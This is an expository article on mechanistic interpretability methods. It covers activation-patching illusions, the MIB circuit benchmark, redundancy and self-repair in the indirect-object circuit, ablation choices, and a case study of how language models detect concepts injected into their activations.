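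A successful edit shows that the behaviour can be controlled from that site, but to claim that the site is special, a researcher has to show that equally well-optimised edits fail elsewhere. Wang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for sparse probes, using random sets of coordinates.

### When a patch opens a dormant route

Researchers can also patch only part of an activation. If v is a direction of length one, h is the current activation and h* comes from the donor, patching along v gives

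h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h)v

which leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that such a patch can change the output through a dormant route, a path that could affect the output but isn't active on the inputs in question.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 if the landmark is in Rome and 1 if it is in Paris, but no later component reads it. The second is always 0 on these inputs, but a positive value would cause a later component to produce the answer "Paris". The current activation is (−1, 0) and the donor's is (1, 0). Replacing the whole current activation with the donor's has no effect on the answer, because the second coordinate stays at 0.

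The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) mixes the two coordinates. The donor's value along v is 0.71 and the current value is −0.71, so patching along v adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris". The patch has turned a difference that the model ignores into a signal on a route that it wasn't using. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model normally reads the landmark's location along v.

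This risk is greatest when researchers find v by training it to change the output, because training can select any direction that does so. One check is to compare patching v alone with patching the whole activation. If patching v alone changes the answer much more, the effect may come from a dormant route.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that researchers would find reasonable. They attributed the illusions observed in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. To illustrate the objection to the definition, suppose x₁ = s and x₂ = −s, and later components read x₁ + x₂, which is always 0. Patching x₁ alone changes this sum. This is the landmark example with its axes rotated by 45 degrees, but here it seems natural to say that x₁ carries s and affects the output. Whether the effect counts as an illusion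 therefore depends partly on which units the researcher considers real.

Both sides can accept that patching shows how the model responds to a change along v. That doesn't mean the model makes such changes in normal operation, but the whole-activation test helps settle whether it does.

### How well the methods score on a benchmark

*MIB* compares localisation methods on shared tasks and models, including name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In its circuit track, a method ranks the connections between components by importance. The benchmark keeps the most important connections, patches all the others with activations from a different input, and computes

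faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that every component is patched. If m is 4 for the full model, −2 for nothing and 2.5 for a circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of different sizes, containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so it penalises circuits that fall short of 1 or overshoot it. Another is the average faithfulness, which rewards methods that find the components that promote the right answer.

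Patching every connection separately is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two inputs or activations. The table gives some results. For the last column, the researchers trained a small model to use a known circuit and tested whether each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others.

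| Method | Distance, name completion in GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Distance, name completion in Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0 is best) | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

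Integrated gradients over inputs had the best average score on the benchmark. Patching each connection did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, even though it measures each connection's effect exactly. The researchers had to run it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. Even the best methods did worse on harder tasks, with a distance of 0.18 on difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B.

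The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. For the sum 17 + 25, one such variable is whether to carry a one. The researcher takes the activation's values along the directions the method proposes and replaces them with the values from 30 + 47, which needs no carrying. If the model stores the variable there, it should answer 32 instead of 42.

The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains directions so that swapping activations along them produces the predicted answers. In Llama-3.1 8B, swapping the continent of a city this way gave the expected result in 75% of cases, averaged over layers. Selecting sparse features achieved 64%, no better than selecting ordinary coordinates (68%), and swapping the whole vector achieved 53%. No method convincingly found the carried 1, and the results in Gemma-2-2B were at chance. The models may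 not compute that variable, or they may encode it in a form that these methods can't detect.

Distributed alignment search is also the kind of method most vulnerable to dormant routes. *MIB* partly guards against misleading directions by including questions whose answers shouldn't change. In the city task, for example, swapping the continent shouldn't change the answer to a question about language. This check catches directions that disturb every answer, but a dormant route could still affect only the intended answer and so go undetected.

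*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Combining the rankings of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. No entry was clearly the best. The one that discarded those connections did very well on name completion, with distances of 0.01 to 0.04, but its distance was 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where attribution patching had scored 0.09.

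One team entered the variable track with two methods that train nonlinear transformations of the activations. These raised the success rate for continents in Llama from 75% to 83% and 84%, but the version tested on the carried 1 did not improve on the earlier result. Arad and colleagues caution that flexible transformations may find features that the model doesn't contain. Control tasks were meant to expose this problem in probes, and higher scores alone can't rule it out.

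### Different circuits for the same computation

A faithful circuit may be only one of many. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The input is five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from uncommon to very common, and added a mixed control condition.

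The search for each circuit started with all of a model's connections and kept only those whose removal changed the model's output by at least a set threshold. Three runs for each combination of condition and model produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, a typical circuit kept about 2,000 of 80,581 connections.

The circuits differed between frequency bands and were larger for rarer words, but this is weak evidence that the model processes rare words in a special way. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped on other bands, and repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no reliable sign of different computations.

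Redundancy is a possible explanation, because if either of two connections can support the behaviour, a search for a small circuit will drop one, and minor differences in the data may determine which. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to switch between copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Six of these models demonstrably used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

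The way researchers test a circuit can hide such variation. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search had removed. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The ranking of methods was also unstable. At equal circuit sizes in models above 160 million parameters, a version of the integrated-gradients method recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while step-by-step removal recovered 79% to 99%. The method that scores best on *MIB* may therefore be a poor choice for a different task.

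Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed more directly that a behaviour doesn't determine a unique explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean functions, such as "A and B", so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms could also match the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the network.

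Such small networks may allow more or fewer alternative explanations than a large model does. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the number of valid explanations grew with network size in these experiments, and their own results suggest that the problem persists in language models.

When C needs only one of A and B, the circuits {A, C} and {B, C} both reproduce the behaviour, so a researcher who finds only one of them will underestimate how many components can contribute to it. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This would reliably identify C, but it could discard both A and B if each appears in only half of the runs, even though the behaviour needs one of them.

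## Separating backup copies from shared work by joint ablation

When either of two components can support a behaviour, removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary, so the researcher has to remove them together to expose the redundancy. The table gives an invented example with two components, A and B, and a score of 10, which could be a probe score or a logit difference. For the last column, the researcher removes both components and then puts A back.

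| How A and B divide the work | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does all of it | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each is a full copy | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| They share it equally | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both are required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joint removal gives 0 in every row, so it is informative only when compared with the single removals:

interaction = drop from removing both − drop from removing A − drop from removing B

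The interaction is the effect of removing A and B together minus the effects of removing each alone. It is 10 − 0 − 0 = 10 when A and B are full copies, 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 when they contribute equal shares, and 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 when both are required. It is also 0 when A contributes the whole effect, but then removing A alone has an effect of 10 and removing B alone has none.

With only two components, restoring A gives the same state as removing B, so those columns match. When the researcher has also corrupted the rest of the network, restoration tests sufficiency separately from removal.

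The pattern in the full-copy row is harder to produce when measuring a linear probe's score than when measuring the model's answer. If A and B each wrote 10 along the probe's direction, the score would be 20, and removing A would halve it. For a score of 10 to stay the same after A is removed, B must write more once A is gone, so B must come after A and depend on it. The rank test for copies would miss such a B because it uses activity in the intact model. The answer can more easily stay the same, because a later component may respond in the same way to a signal of 10 or 20, or because a second route carries the same information, as in He and Wu's models with an extra connection.

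### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example of redundancy is the name-completion mechanism in GPT-2 small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). They called the task indirect object identification. When the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three attention heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Earlier heads detect that "John" appears twice and steer the name movers away from "John".

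Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect of removing these three name movers. The model's margin (the logit difference between the correct name and the other one) averages 2.57, of which the name movers directly contribute 2.52. Yet removing them lowers the margin by only 0.28. The original study had already identified eight other heads, the backup name movers, that help to compensate.

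| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If A is the name movers and B is the backups, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, so the two groups are partly redundant. The drops for random sets of the same size were roughly additive, so the extra damage probably isn't just from removing many heads. About half of the margin remains when all eleven heads are removed, so the groups aren't full copies that together produce the whole margin.

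Removing the name movers raises the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues emphasise this increase of 1.1, but the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises by about 1.2, from −0.77 to 0.39. These 133 include two heads that normally lower the logit of the correct name. Some of the compensation may therefore come from heads lowering that logit less, rather than from heads taking over for the name movers.

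### Early reports of self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath and colleagues described it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) after removing whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model. They also gave two simple ways a later component could keep an output constant.

Suppose one component writes x = 5 and a later component adds f. If f is always −x, the output is 0 in the intact model, and removing x leaves it at 0 because f also becomes 0. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure, and the component responsible is always active. The later component could instead act only when x is missing, so that f is 0 while x has its normal value and 5 after x is removed. The output is then 5 in both cases.

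Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect on ordinary text, in models from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed one attention head at a time and computed

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports it for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. The paper concludes that a single clear mechanism is unlikely.

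Part of self-repair doesn't require any component to react. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the scale rises by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation could account for as much as 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small groups of MLP neurons that erase some of what earlier components write. Different neurons do this on different prompts.

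### Conditional co-ablation

A backup that matters only after damage should be easiest to find in a damaged model. Gong and colleagues therefore start with a set S of components already known to matter and test every other component u twice:

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is absent − effect of removing u when S is present

They measure an effect by how much the logits change relative to one another, using the variance of the changes over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Changes to improbable tokens therefore count for little. Without the subtraction, heads that are important whether or not S is present would rank high.

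In the two-component table, the corresponding difference in score drops equals the interaction. If A and B are full copies, removing B lowers the score by 10 when A is absent and leaves it unchanged when A is present. Gong and colleagues prove a general version for the logit changes, before the variance is taken. The difference for u equals the sum of its interactions with every pair, triple and larger combination that includes members of S, so the method captures all these interactions without testing each combination.

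They also prove that measurements on the intact model can miss a backup completely. A simplified version of their example is

output = 10 × (q + (1 − q)b)

where q is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is absent, and b does the same for the backup. In the intact model q is 1, so b is multiplied by zero. Removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect, just as with an irrelevant component. Once q is 0, the output is 10b, and removing the backup lowers it from 10 to 0. No score based only on a component's activity, its gradient and its single-ablation effect in the intact model can tell the two apart.

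The proof doesn't cover every measurement on an intact model. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the last token to the correct name identified the backups in GPT-2 small with an AUROC of 0.96. This method requires already knowing what a backup should look like.

Gong and colleagues tested their score by using the three name movers as S and checking whether the eight backups ranked above the other 133 heads. The AUROC was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of four methods that score each head in the intact model. Measuring effects only after the removal, without subtraction, gave 0.758. Despite the high AUROC, only four of the eight backups ranked among the top eight heads, and six among the top 20.

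A high AUROC could also arise if damage of any kind made late heads more important. A control for this used the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. With these sets as S, the AUROC was about 0.40, slightly below chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal causes.

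In another test, they removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, so the changes in those heads support the answer. Freezing the documented backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. The test can't distinguish a head that takes over from one that stops opposing the answer, because freezing either one prevents its change and lowers the margin.

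The evidence from other settings is weaker. Across 12 combinations of removed heads and prompt types, the score's average rank correlation with the repair measured by freezing was only 0.12. Another test used eight other models on repeated sequences, where certain heads predict the next token by finding what followed the current token earlier. In every model, removing these heads along with the ones the method chose did more damage than removing them along with random heads, but a gradient-based alternative applied to the intact model did about as well on average. The method also can't find S itself.

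### Compensation as released opposition

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating components in self-repair already oppose a signal in the intact model, so they aren't reacting to damage. On this account, ablating the source of the signal weakens that opposition, and researchers mistake the weakening for help.

Four models with seven to nine billion parameters judged statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, replacing the activity of one or two MLP neurons with its value from the partner statement reduced the verdict margin by 53% to 57%. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to a single neuron in layer 18 lowered the combined margin for the two statements from 7.78 to 3.67.

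Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these verdict neurons carry more than half of the effect, but if the effects simply add, a reduction of 53% means that a neuron carries about a quarter of the verdict, which is still a lot for one neuron. The share is about half the percentage because a swap removes evidence for the right answer and also adds evidence for the wrong one. Swapping the activity of a neuron that carried the whole verdict would turn 7.78 into −7.78, a reduction of 200%.

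To vary the signal gradually, they set a neuron's activity to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

where λ is the dose, m is the average of its activities on the two statements, and Δ is its activity on the partner statement minus its activity on the current one. Suppose the activity is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4, so a dose of 1 gives 6, as in the intact model. A dose of 0 gives the neutral value 4, and a dose of −1 gives 2, the value for the false statement.

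At each dose, they measured how much a later unit contributed by replacing its activity with the value from the partner statement and recording the drop in the margin. (They gave the partner run the same dose, so its verdict neurons moved in the opposite direction.) The contribution approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the unit's contribution at the neutral dose, and γ measures how strongly that contribution follows the verdict neurons. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its γ is negative and a relay if its γ is positive.

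For a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, own averages about −0.22 and γ is −0.73. In the intact model, the neuron contributes −0.22 − 0.73 = −0.95, which counts against the verdict. Its contribution is −0.22 at the neutral dose and 0.51 at a dose of −1. An ablation that sets the dose to neutral would therefore raise the contribution by 0.73, which looks like compensation even though the contribution has only become less negative.

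Of 81 later units in the four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. The researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so other units may have a different balance. The size of a unit's slope correlated with how well its input weights matched the direction that the verdict neurons write (0.55 to 0.82 across models), which supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation.

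The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. But Ahmad and colleagues report that a curve predicted them better, and the responses levelled off beyond −1. The data therefore show a smooth response that is roughly linear within the normal range.

They found a similar pattern in the indirect-object circuit when they varied the two name movers in layer 9. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), which lowers the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest, a backup name mover, had a slope of −0.13.

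### Where the two accounts conflict

A negative slope means that a unit contributes more as the original signal weakens. Backups also do this, so the slope alone doesn't favour released opposition over backups. Even the dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof fits the dose formula. With q as the dose, removing that backup lowers the output by 10 × (1 − q), so own is 10 and γ is −10.

The main disagreements are about whether the compensating component helps or opposes the answer in the intact model, and whether it responds gradually or switches on. The invented example below shows how such a component's contribution changes as the original signal falls from full strength to zero.

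| Type of compensation | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released opposition | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradual backup | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Switching backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Complete ablation produces the same rise of 4 in every row, so telling these types apart requires partial ablation and measuring the component's contribution before any damage. Gong and colleagues ran such an experiment by reducing the name movers' output to zero in steps of a quarter. Removing one backup lowered the margin by an average of 0.047 when the name movers were at full strength, and by 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 at the successive steps.

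The even steps support Ahmad and colleagues' claim of a gradual response. But the backups help the answer from the start, so they are not fully dormant, at least on average. This supports Gong and colleagues' view that the backups are more than released opponents.

Both kinds of compensation can also occur in one model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided self-repair on the indirect-object task among heads that normally suppress the answer, all other components, and normalisation. When they removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, compensation restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other components. The 0.51 may include components that just opposed the answer less, so it isn't a reliable measure of backups.

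Compensation also depended on model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters compensated fully, while one with 12 billion still lost 0.38 logits. The smaller model had about 1.1 logits of suppression to release, and the larger one had 0.2. Ablation may therefore underestimate a head's importance more in small models, though the result covers only one task.

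The two accounts seem to disagree most clearly about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues describe it as a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no clear slope for the same head (−0.012, standard error 0.007).

The measurements may explain the difference. A direct contribution excludes the effects of later heads, which could cancel the increase, while Ahmad and colleagues' measure includes them. The interventions also differ, because Gong and colleagues set the name movers' entire output to zero, while a dose changes only what differs between two prompts. A head that responds to the absence of a name mover, regardless of which name the mover would have copied, could respond to zeroing but not to a dose.

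An experiment to separate the accounts would apply both interventions to the same heads in small steps and record both direct and total contributions. It would have to plot each head's contributions separately for each prompt. If a head switches on at 80% signal strength on some prompts and at 30% on others, its average contribution rises smoothly even though each response is a jump. The existing curves average over many prompts, so they can't rule out such jumps.

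A jump from near zero on individual prompts would be evidence of a switch. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would be contradicted by a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model but becomes active under ablation. A steady change from the first small step would support their account. Slightly strengthening the name movers would be another check, since a gradual response should reverse direction, while a switched-off backup should stay off.

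### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The result can also depend on what replaces the removed output. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Researchers can instead use the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on another input (resample ablation), as in activation patching. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these two methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. On the indirect-object task, for example, they can remove information about a name while preserving general information about grammar.

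The dose formula makes the differences concrete. Take the neuron with an activity of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Solving for the dose that a replacement value v produces gives

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

| Ablation | Value inserted | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 |
| Mean of a balanced set, here 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Resample from a similar true statement | 6 | 1 |
| Resample from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 |

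Here, zero ablation pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does, instead of neutralising the signal. Resampling either leaves the signal unchanged or reverses it, so the signal is neutral on average but not in any single run.

Mean ablation is neutral for this pair but not for every pair. If another true statement gives 5 and its partner gives 4.6, the same mean of 4 produces a dose of −4 because the two values are so close. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of name mover 9.6 produced a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9. Such uneven doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw in self-repair.

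The choice of replacement value also affects normalisation. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The final normalisation amplified the remaining signal on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 99% after mean ablation and on 91% after resampling. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation requires larger circuits to maintain performance, and suggests that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give relevant later ones unusual inputs. A researcher who uses zero ablation might therefore conclude that a process is more distributed than it is.

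Methods differ in how sensitive they are to the choice of replacement for a head's output. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by single ablation, the AUROC for finding the backups was 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means and 0.69 with resampling. Conditional co-ablation stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 across all three. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learns from examples to answer addition problems with a number one too high. Removing the heads responsible made it return to ordinary addition, whether the researchers used zeros, averages or outputs from matched inputs.

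Means or resampled outputs from closely matched prompts are a sensible starting point for joint ablation, because zeroing many components together can take the model far from its normal states. Resampled outputs for A and B should come from the same donor prompt. Otherwise, A's replacement might favour "Mary" while B's favours "John", and the test would introduce a conflict between them instead of removing their shared signal. Repeating the test with zeros and with random sets of components of the same size helps show whether a large interaction reflects redundancy or general disruption.

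## A worked case: how a model detects a concept injected into its activations

Researchers have used many of these methods to study how some language models detect a concept injected into their activations. They add the direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Some models sometimes answer yes and name the concept, although nothing in the text reveals the injection. Because the researchers know where the signal enters, they can trace it to the answer.

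### The experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran the experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. He got a direction for each word by recording the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the direction at one layer while the model read the question and wrote its reply.

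A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own words. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

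An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and "yes" answers did not become more common. Evidence from other models is mixed, so each new model needs its own control. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites work in which injections shifted answers towards "yes", while *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found no such shift on false factual questions in models that process both text and images.

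Lindsey leaves the mechanism open. A model might have one general system that represents its own "thoughts" and can answer any question about them, or several narrow circuits that each support one kind of report. He considers narrow circuits the most prosaic explanation, and another of his experiments supports that explanation. He wrote an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Injecting that word's direction into earlier activations made the model more likely to claim the word as its own. This worked best slightly over halfway through the network, at a different layer from the one where detecting injected concepts worked best.

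### Two possible mechanisms

Even a circuit that only detects injections could be localised or distributed. If it is localised, a single component or direction detects the disturbance and determines the model's answer. Removing this detector should then stop the model from reporting injections, and inserting its output into a run without an injection should make the model report one falsely.

If detection is instead distributed, many components each respond to a small part of the disturbance, so stopping the model's reports should require removing many of them together.

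In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism mainly in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. In most experiments they injected concepts at layer 37. They counted any coherent report of an injection as a detection, even if the model named the wrong concept, so their rates aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%.

Across 500 concepts, the model detected 38% of injections on average. It never detected 63 of the concepts and detected 55 others at least 90% of the time. It gave no false alarms, but only on prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

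### Testing for a single direction

If detection depended on a single direction, the model would detect some concepts more often than others only because their vectors extend different distances along that direction. Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into those that the model detected in at least 32% of trials and those that it detected less often. They used the difference between the two groups' average vectors as a candidate direction. They then swapped parts of the vectors between the groups and measured detection again.

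| Injected vector | Better-detected concepts (%) | Less-detected concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 66 | about 9 |
| Value along the candidate direction swapped | 39.0 | 34.2 |
| Everything else swapped | 44.4 | 32.8 |

Both swaps had large effects of similar size. If a single direction determined detection, the first swap would have reversed the two groups' detection rates and the second would have had no effect. A direction that the researchers fitted to predict detection rates did not fully explain those rates either.

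The researchers also injected the difference between two concepts' vectors and, separately, its reverse. If detection required a high value along one direction, at most one of these two opposite vectors could trigger it. Both triggered it in 23.3% of pairs of better-detected concepts and 3.2% of pairs of less-detected ones. These tests are evidence against detection depending on a single direction at the injection layer, but one later component could still respond to many directions.

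### The gates

Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they patched its output from injected runs into runs without an injection. Replacing a whole attention layer had little effect.

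Layer 45 is evidently important, but the model still made more than half of its detections after the researchers replaced that layer. They therefore used transcoders with about 262,000 features per layer to divide the MLP outputs into sparse features. They selected the 200 features whose direct contribution to the output most strongly favoured "No" over "Yes". These features, which they call gates, are in layers 45 to 61.

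The top-ranked gate is feature 9959 in layer 45. In ordinary text, it responds to words that come just before or form part of an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "can't say no". In the experiment, it is most active without an injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept's direction.

The main intervention sets a feature to its value from a run without an injection. Macar and colleagues call this ablation, but for a gate it means switching the feature back on. Resetting up to 200 of the top-ranked gates lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Conversely, giving the gates their values from runs with an injection produced false reports in up to 25.1% of trials without one.

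Applying the same two interventions to the 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes" had no meaningful effect. The model therefore seems to report an injection mainly because the features behind its default "No" become weaker, not because features that favour "Yes" become stronger. The results apply to the gates as a group, so they don't show how much feature 9959 contributes alone.

### The evidence carriers

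To find what lowers the gates' activity when a concept is present, Macar and colleagues searched for earlier features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output suppresses the gates. They found hundreds of thousands, which they call evidence carriers. These are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection.

Some carriers are specific to a subject. One responds to geological terms and activates when the injected concept is granite, while another responds to astronomy and activates for constellations. Others, which respond to interjections and informal transitions, activate for many concepts.

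The table compares the interventions on 100 randomly chosen concepts. For the last column, the researchers made the model begin its reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then tested whether the model could name the concept.

| Features | Detection after resetting them in injected runs | False reports after inserting their injected values | Correct naming after resetting them |
|---|---|---|---|
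| Up to 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | up to 25.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| About 441,000 carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | about 10.5% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

To test the link between the two groups, the researchers reset the carriers and measured the activity of feature 9959 for six concepts. The activity rose from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950. Some rise was likely because they had selected these carriers for their estimated effect on the gate. But resetting features with a weak estimated effect left the gate almost unchanged, and the researchers found the same pattern for two other gates.

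The carriers don't contribute equally. Resetting the top 5% raised the activity of feature 9959 substantially, and for another gate in layer 45 the top 20% accounted for most of the rise. The 441,000 carriers also include those for many different concepts. A carrier for geological terms may do nothing when the concept is bread, so far fewer carriers could matter for any one injection. Computing the effective number of contributors separately for each concept would show how many do.

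Macar and colleagues describe the carriers as a collective, redundant representation. Detection fell gradually as the carriers were removed. This fits each carrier contributing part of the signal better than each holding a full copy, because with full copies detection should stay the same until almost all of them were gone. However, an average over 100 concepts could hide sudden drops for individual concepts.

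The carriers also don't fully explain what happens at the gates. Setting all the carriers to the values they take during an injection produced fewer false reports than doing the same with the gates, possibly because the gates also respond to the injected direction itself, which remains in the residual stream during a real injection but is absent from this test. The transcoders may also miss part of the signal.

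### Coding, writing, travel and use

The injected concept lies along one direction because the researchers put it there. In the layers just after the injection, the information that something is unusual is spread across many features, which differ between concepts. At the gates, it is concentrated in a small set of features whose activity falls whichever concept is injected.

Many carriers each push the gates down a little, so the writing is distributed. The signal travels through the layers from the injection at layer 37 to the carriers and then to the gates. It may not need to travel between tokens, because the injection in Lindsey's procedure also covers the last token before the reply. That could explain why no single attention layer mattered much. When the injection covers only the user's message, attention has to carry the signal to the reply, and the broadcast heads in *Verbalizable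 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* were important for this.

The model relies heavily on the gates to answer "Do you detect an injected thought?", but it can still often name the concept after the researchers switch the gates back on, so naming must also use other routes. *Did I See It or Think It?* provides evidence of a similar separation between detecting and naming in Qwen3-VL-8B, which reported 61% of concept injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials.

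### Why a partial investigation would mislead

An invented example with simpler numbers shows how the same circuit can look localised or unimportant. Suppose a gate's activity is 4,000 without an injection, and the model outputs "No" whenever that activity is at least 3,000. An injection activates 4,000 carriers, each of which lowers the gate's activity by 0.5, so the activity falls to 2,000 and the model outputs "Yes".

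The gate's activity alone perfectly separates injected from normal runs. Setting it back to 4,000 restores the "No", which seems to confirm that the gate is the detector. Removing one carrier raises the gate's activity only from 2,000 to 2,000.5, which doesn't change the answer. Testing each of the 4,000 carriers separately would therefore make them all look unnecessary, even though removing any 2,000 together would change the answer.

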